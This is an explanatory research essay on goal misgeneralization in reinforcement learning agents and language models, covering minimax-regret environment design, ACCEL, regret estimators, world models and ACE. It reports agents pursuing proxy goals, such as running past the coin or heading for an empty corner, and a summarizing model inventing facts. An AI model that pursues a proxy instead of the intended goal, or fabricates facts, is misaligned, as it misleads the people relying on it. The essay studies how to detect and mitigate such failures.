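Developers also train language models on generated problems and use a program to check the answers. The generator can supply endless new numbers and wordings while the form of the problem and the method of checking stay the same. Shah and colleagues tested a language model in a similar situation, but they put the generated problems in its prompt instead of training it on them.

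The model was Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and dates from 2021. It had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking a user for the unknown values and then giving the answer. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with randomly chosen numbers and letters, and every example had exactly two unknowns. Shah and colleagues then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns.

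Several rules fit the ten examples equally well. The table shows how many questions each rule would lead Gopher to ask:

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour matched the last rule. It handled one and three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first responded "What's 6?" The instructions at the top of the prompt stated the intended rule, which was to give the value once all the variables were known, but the examples seem to have influenced Gopher more.

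The team's other attempts with language models were less successful. They suspected that a model prompted to summarize news articles might learn that stating real-world facts was important, and would then invent facts when summarizing an essay that contained none. The model sometimes made up facts, but the author recalls that its behaviour was mostly odd and did not look like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

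Neither test shows what a model would learn from training. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and ten examples are far fewer than a training run uses. Gopher is also an old model, and a current one may well avoid the same mistake.

The reasoning about distinguishing levels still carries over. A generator might produce only equations with exactly one solution, with a checker that compares the model's final number with the right one. A model that tries to say what is true about the equation and a model that always produces a number would then earn the same reward if both can do the algebra. Adding equations with no solution would distinguish the two models only if the checker also accepted "no solution" as an answer. Otherwise, it would penalize the model that was right.

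## Searching for levels that separate the goals

Once designers have identified a fixed feature, they can usually see how to vary it, for example by moving the coin, reversing the proportion of keys to chests or adding a partner who makes mistakes. They can't do this for a feature they haven't thought of. But an agent that pursues a wrong goal gets much less reward than it could in some levels, and a program can search for those levels. Nobody needs to know beforehand what is wrong with the agent.

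### Regret

The search needs a measure of how badly the agent does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses regret, which is the return of the best possible policy in a level minus the return of the current policy π:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Both returns refer to the intended goal. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for the cheese. If the cheese is 10 steps away and the discount factor is 0.999, the best possible return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there gets no reward, so its regret is about 0.99. When the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse's regret is zero if it takes the shortest path.

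Searching for levels with a low return would not work as well, because every agent gets zero return in a level where walls cut off the cheese. Regret in such a level is zero, since the best policy gets nothing either. In the paper's test of the low-return search, levels with unreachable cheese made up around 80% of the collected levels for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

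With regret as the measure, training becomes a contest between the agent and a second program, the adversary. The adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to do better in them. The aim is a policy with the lowest possible worst-case regret:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is any distribution over the levels the adversary can choose from, and G(π; Λ) is the average regret of policy π on levels drawn from Λ. This objective is called minimax expected regret. The idea goes back to Leonard Savage's 1951 work on statistical decisions. Researchers began using it to choose training levels in 2020, in a field they call unsupervised environment design.

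If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary can put the cheese somewhere else in every level. The mouse then misses nearly all the reward, no matter how rarely the original generator moves the cheese.

### Why Theorem 2 holds

Theorem 2 concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. On any deployment distribution over the same set of levels, the return of such a policy is within ε of the best possible return on the intended goal. The proof takes three steps:

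1. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution itself, so the policy's regret there is no higher than its worst-case regret.
2. The worst-case regret is, by assumption, at most ε above the lowest possible.
3. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can do the best thing in every level.

The policy's regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. The argument uses neither the proxy goal nor α, the share of distinguishing levels in training. If a policy loses 0.5 in levels with moved cheese, and these levels make up 1% of training, its average loss from the wrong goal is only 0.005. It can therefore still be nearly optimal under ordinary training, as Theorem 1 allows. But its worst-case regret is at least 0.5, so the minimax objective with an ε of 0.01 excludes it.

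Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Designers who want protection against every change of distribution are therefore looking for exactly these policies, whatever training method they use.

The same ε is far harder to achieve here than in ordinary training, because a single maze in which the mouse gets lost can raise the worst-case regret to nearly 1 while hardly affecting the average. The theorem also assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels. If the regret on the adversary's levels is δ below the highest possible, the bound on the agent's loss grows to ε + δ. An adversary that never finds a level with moved cheese could have a δ of nearly 1, in which case the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

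Minimizing worst-case regret has a further problem when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. Suppose two levels look the same at the start, but the coin is off the screen to the left in one and to the right in the other, and the agent has time to search only one side. If finding the coin is worth 1, every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in at least one of these levels. Reducing a regret of 0.4 in another level therefore doesn't lower the worst-case regret. An agent could minimize worst-case regret and still miss many coins that it can see.

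*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proposes a remedy. Its method first finds a policy that minimizes worst-case regret. It then keeps that policy's behaviour in the adversary's levels, minimizes regret in the remaining levels, and repeats this until it has covered every level. The three maze games in the 2025 experiments don't have this difficulty because the agent always sees the whole maze.

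### Keeping the useful levels

No program can check every possible level, so practical methods approximate the adversary. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) develops one such method, robust prioritized level replay, from an earlier method. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of the levels with the highest estimated regret so far and chooses at random between two kinds of round.

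In a search round, the ordinary generator produces new levels and the agent plays them without learning. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level and adds the level to the buffer if its regret is high enough, replacing one with lower regret. In a replay round, the agent plays levels from the buffer and PPO updates its policy. The program then updates their regret estimates.

Levels with high regret are more likely to be replayed. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) also describes giving priority to levels whose regret has not been estimated recently, since a level that was hard for the agent a million steps ago may be easy now.

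It may seem wasteful that the agent does not learn from the new levels. But they come from the original generator, and training on them would pull the policy back towards whatever works on average. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the damage. If the agent trains on regret-maximizing levels with probability p and on random levels otherwise, its worst-case regret at equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, exceeds the lowest possible by at most

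2 · (B⁺ − B⁻) · (1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. For returns between 0 and 1, a p of 0.9 allows an excess of 0.2, and a p of 0.5 allows an excess of 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels removes the excess. Jiang and colleagues also found that it improved performance on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks.

In the goal misgeneralization experiments, the buffer held 4,096 levels, and training averaged two search rounds for every replay round. If each search round produced 256 new levels, one for each parallel copy of the game, the program examined about 3.1 million levels during training. At an α of 1%, about 31,000 of these were distinguishing, several times as many as the buffer could hold. At 0.001%, there were only about 31, which replay could repeat many times but not add to.

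### Editing levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduces ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", which starts with the same buffer and creates new levels by editing old ones. After each replay round, the program makes small random changes to the replayed levels, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent plays the edited levels without learning from them, and those with high regret enter the buffer, where they may be edited again.

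ACCEL relies on small edits usually changing regret only a little, so that the neighbours of a useful level tend to be useful too. For a mouse that heads for the corner, this is true of only some edits. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, moving a distant wall leaves the mouse's regret high. But moving the cheese from the corner to a nearby square off the mouse's path can raise the mouse's regret from zero to nearly one. ACCEL should therefore be good at producing more distinguishing levels once it has one, but finding the first is largely a matter of luck unless the edits can move the cheese.

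In its main experiments, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* deliberately used edits that could not turn an ordinary level into one that separates the goals. In the cheese games, each edit made 12 random changes to a level, adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting position. Because the edits never moved the cheese, they could produce new levels that separate the goals only by varying levels that already did.

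### Two estimates of regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in each level, which an algorithm can compute for the maze games. For the cheese games, it finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, which gives a best return of γ^(d−1). In Keys and Chests, the best order depends on all the distances, so the program checks 21,600 possible sequences of keys and chests. The paper calls this the oracle-latest estimator because it compares the exact best return with the current policy's latest average return.

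Few games are simple enough for this. The max-latest estimator instead takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level:

estimated regret = highest return so far − latest average return

This estimator can miss levels where the mouse pursues the wrong goal. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a level, its highest return there is zero, and so is the estimated regret, just as it would be if the cheese were walled off. The estimate rises only after the mouse has reached the cheese by chance at least once. PPO agents choose their actions partly at random, so this will often happen in a small maze.

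Other published estimators have similar gaps. The last column of the table shows what their formulas imply for a solvable level where the mouse always goes to an empty corner and has never reached the cheese.

| Estimator | What it measures | Score for this level |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle-latest | Best possible return minus current average | High |
| Max-latest | Highest return so far minus current average | Zero |
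| MaxMC | Highest return so far minus the critic's predictions | Zero or below |
| Positive value loss | How far results exceed the critic's predictions | Low |
| Learnability | p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate | Zero |
| Maximized negative advantage | How far results fall short of the best value the critic predicted along the way | Zero after a correction for unsolvable levels |

Maximized negative advantage is the newest of these. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that positive value loss and MaxMC overlook the hardest levels because both depend on the agent doing well there at least occasionally. Their own measure favors levels where the agent does worse than its critic predicted. In principle, this suits the problem very well, since a mouse whose critic predicts a reward in the corner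 will do worse than predicted when the corner is empty. But a critic can also overestimate the value of unsolvable levels, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes levels with moved cheese that the agent has never solved.

Regret is hard to measure, and researchers have responded in several ways. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in the level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments and selects levels by learnability instead. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. If a mouse finds moved cheese by accident in 5% of attempts, the level's learnability would be about 0.05, out of a maximum of 0.25, while its regret would be about 0.95. The level might still get into training, because levels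 the agent has fully mastered score zero. As of the 2025 paper, nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for wrong goals.

Another option, used by PAIRED, the original method of this kind from 2020, is to train a second agent and use its return as an estimate of the best possible return. The estimate is only useful if the second agent does better than the first. If both agents headed for the corner, the estimated regret would be zero. This seems a real possibility, since agents trained with different seeds all ran past the coin in CoinRun.

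### Results in the maze games

The 2025 experiments compared replay and ACCEL, each with both estimators, against domain randomization at the same shares of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%, where domain randomization failed, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive share tested. By the same kind of estimate as for replay, the generator would have given it only about 16 distinguishing levels in the cheese games at 0.001%, so editing evidently helped a great deal. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust combination overall, but it still improved on domain randomization in the cheese games.

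These agents did better because they trained on a different mix of levels. In nearly every case, distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the adversary's choices than of the generator's output. The adversary's share still fell as α fell, and when it became too small, the agents went back to pursuing the proxy. Some agents also failed to collect the cheese in certain parts of the maze, even though they collected it elsewhere.

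The regret-based methods were much less sensitive than domain randomization to how conspicuous the proxy was. Adding extra copies of the dish to the agent's input barely changed their performance or the share of distinguishing levels they selected. This is probably because the search depends on how much reward an agent misses, regardless of which feature the agent followed instead.

Keys and Chests was the exception: ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels in this game have only 3 chests, while ordinary levels have 10, so the agent is less likely to get a high return by chance in distinguishing levels. The estimator uses the highest return so far as the best possible return, so it underestimates regret in these levels. As a result, the adversary failed to favour them, and ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by producing more of the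 wrong levels. Replay, which cannot edit levels, was affected less. ACCEL did well in the same game with exact regret, so the estimator caused the poor result.

Every method learned from the same number of timesteps, but regret-based methods used additional timesteps to evaluate levels, and a run in the cheese games took about 80 minutes instead of 40. The extra time does not explain their advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish, where much longer training with domain randomization still did worse than most of these methods.

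A 13-by-13 maze is also easier to search than a larger environment. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, notes that random sampling becomes less likely to produce a useful level as the number of things that can vary grows. Mead and colleagues give the example of a maze with a key and a locked door. Few random mazes require the key, because the agent can usually walk around the door. They found that replay methods failed in larger environments of this kind. They instead trained a generator that builds each part of the level only when the agent is about to see it, so the generator can get feedback on each part rather than a single score for the whole maze. They report that it did better as the environments grew. They tested whether agents could solve hard levels, so their results don't show how well such a generator would find levels that expose a wrong goal.

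### When no level separates the goals

When α is exactly 0, replay has no distinguishing levels to find. A policy that is optimal for the proxy then has no regret on any available level, however the adversary reorders or repeats the levels. Such a policy meets the minimax objective exactly but can still fail in deployment. This does not contradict Theorem 2, because the deployment levels are then outside the set the adversary can choose from.

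The appendix of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests what happens when ACCEL can go beyond the generator. It compares four sets of edits, described here for Cheese in the Corner:

| Version of ACCEL | What the edits do to the cheese |
|---|---|
| Identity | Leave it where it is |
| Constant | Always reset it, to a random square with probability α and otherwise to the corner |
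| Binomial | Reset it in the same way in about 65% of edited levels, and leave it in the rest |
| Unrestricted | Always move it to a random square |

The main experiments use the identity version. The constant version did worse, because at a small α nearly every edit of a distinguishing level puts the cheese back in the corner. The binomial version fell between the two. Only the unrestricted version could fill its buffer with distinguishing levels when α was 0, and it did so with either estimator.

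The unrestricted edits could move the cheese because someone had written an edit that moves it. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit chooses with equal probability between the proportions of the ordinary levels and those of the test levels. A designer who knew enough to write these edits could also have changed the generator. The experiment shows that ACCEL does not depend on the generator if its edits can reach the right levels, but it gives no reason to think that ACCEL would discover a feature that neither the generator nor the edits can change.

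The search is still useful when a generator can vary many features and nobody knows which matter. A CoinRun editor that could change the position, colour, shape and number of every object could produce levels that separate most of the goals in the earlier inventory. But an editor that only moves objects would never produce a red coin, and a mouse or player that pursues yellow things would have no regret in any level that editor could make.

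The method also needs correct rewards in the levels it finds. This matters more than in ordinary training because the search looks for unusual levels, where reward code is most likely to have faults. Suppose a fault rewards touching a certain kind of crate in one CoinRun level in 100,000. Under domain randomization, the fault would hardly affect what the agent learns. An adversary would select that level because an agent going for the coin misses the reward for touching the crate, and would replay the level until the agent learned to go for the crate.

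### World models

A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next in an environment. An agent can then train on its predictions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions world models and simulators as ways to give agents a very wide range of situations. If a world model could generate levels that no programmer had thought of, the adversary would have more levels to choose from.

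Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, combined a world model with level replay in seven Procgen games. They recorded play by expert, mediocre and random agents and trained a diffusion model to predict the next screen from the last four screens and actions. Other networks learned from the same recordings to predict rewards and the end of the episode. They then trained a new agent entirely on imagined episodes. Each episode started from a recorded screen, and the program replayed the starting points with the highest positive value loss. The agent did better on unfamiliar levels of the same games than agents trained with the comparison methods.

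They also varied the length of the imagined episodes so that the agent could not exploit a fixed length. Episode length stayed fixed in Monster Gridworld.

The approach is less promising for features that were fixed in the recordings. If it were applied to ordinary CoinRun levels, every starting screen would come from a level with the coin at the end, so the world model would have no examples of a coin anywhere else. It might still produce one by mistake, or because it had learned to draw coins independently of walls, but then the predicted reward might be wrong. The reward network would have been trained only on rewards received where a coin and a wall appear together. Like the critic of the original CoinRun agent, it could predict those rewards equally well from the wall. An agent in an imagined level with a moved coin might then be rewarded for running past the coin to the wall.

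Güzel and colleagues did not set out to test this. They hope that much larger world models, trained on a broad range of data, will eventually replace the small ones. The training data for such a model might well include coins in many places, and the model could widen the set of levels considerably. It would still need a source of rewards without the original game's ambiguity.

### Learning from levels without rewards

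An earlier method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), needs no rewards in the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested this proprietary remedy in their 2023 replication of the CoinRun failure. Their agent first trained with the coin at the end of the level. It then explored 50 levels where the coin was in random places. It mostly moved right, and recorded the first 50 timesteps of each level.

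The algorithm compared these recordings with data on rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original levels. It then produced two candidate reward functions that both fit the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. To choose between them, the program could show a person one typical image for each and ask which was correct. The agent then trained for another 100,000 timesteps on levels with moved coins, with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the question and optimized the average of the two functions.

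These are the scores on 50,000 test levels with the coin in a random place:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random right-mover | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than four times the standard agent's improvement over the random right-mover. ACE collected about 13 more coins per hundred levels than the standard agent and still missed 28. They do not report how an agent trained with real rewards for the same 100,000 timesteps would have done, so it is hard to say how many misses come from the estimated reward function and how many from too little training. Still, in the level where the standard agent leaves the coin behind and jumps against the end wall, the ACE agent goes back for the coin, which suggests a change of goal. Because the algorithm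 is proprietary, other researchers cannot easily check how it arrives at its two candidates.

ACE replaces the rewards in the new levels with a single answer from a person, but it still needs those levels. If the coin had been at the end of all 50, the two reward functions would have matched on them, and the person could not have used the images to choose between the functions.
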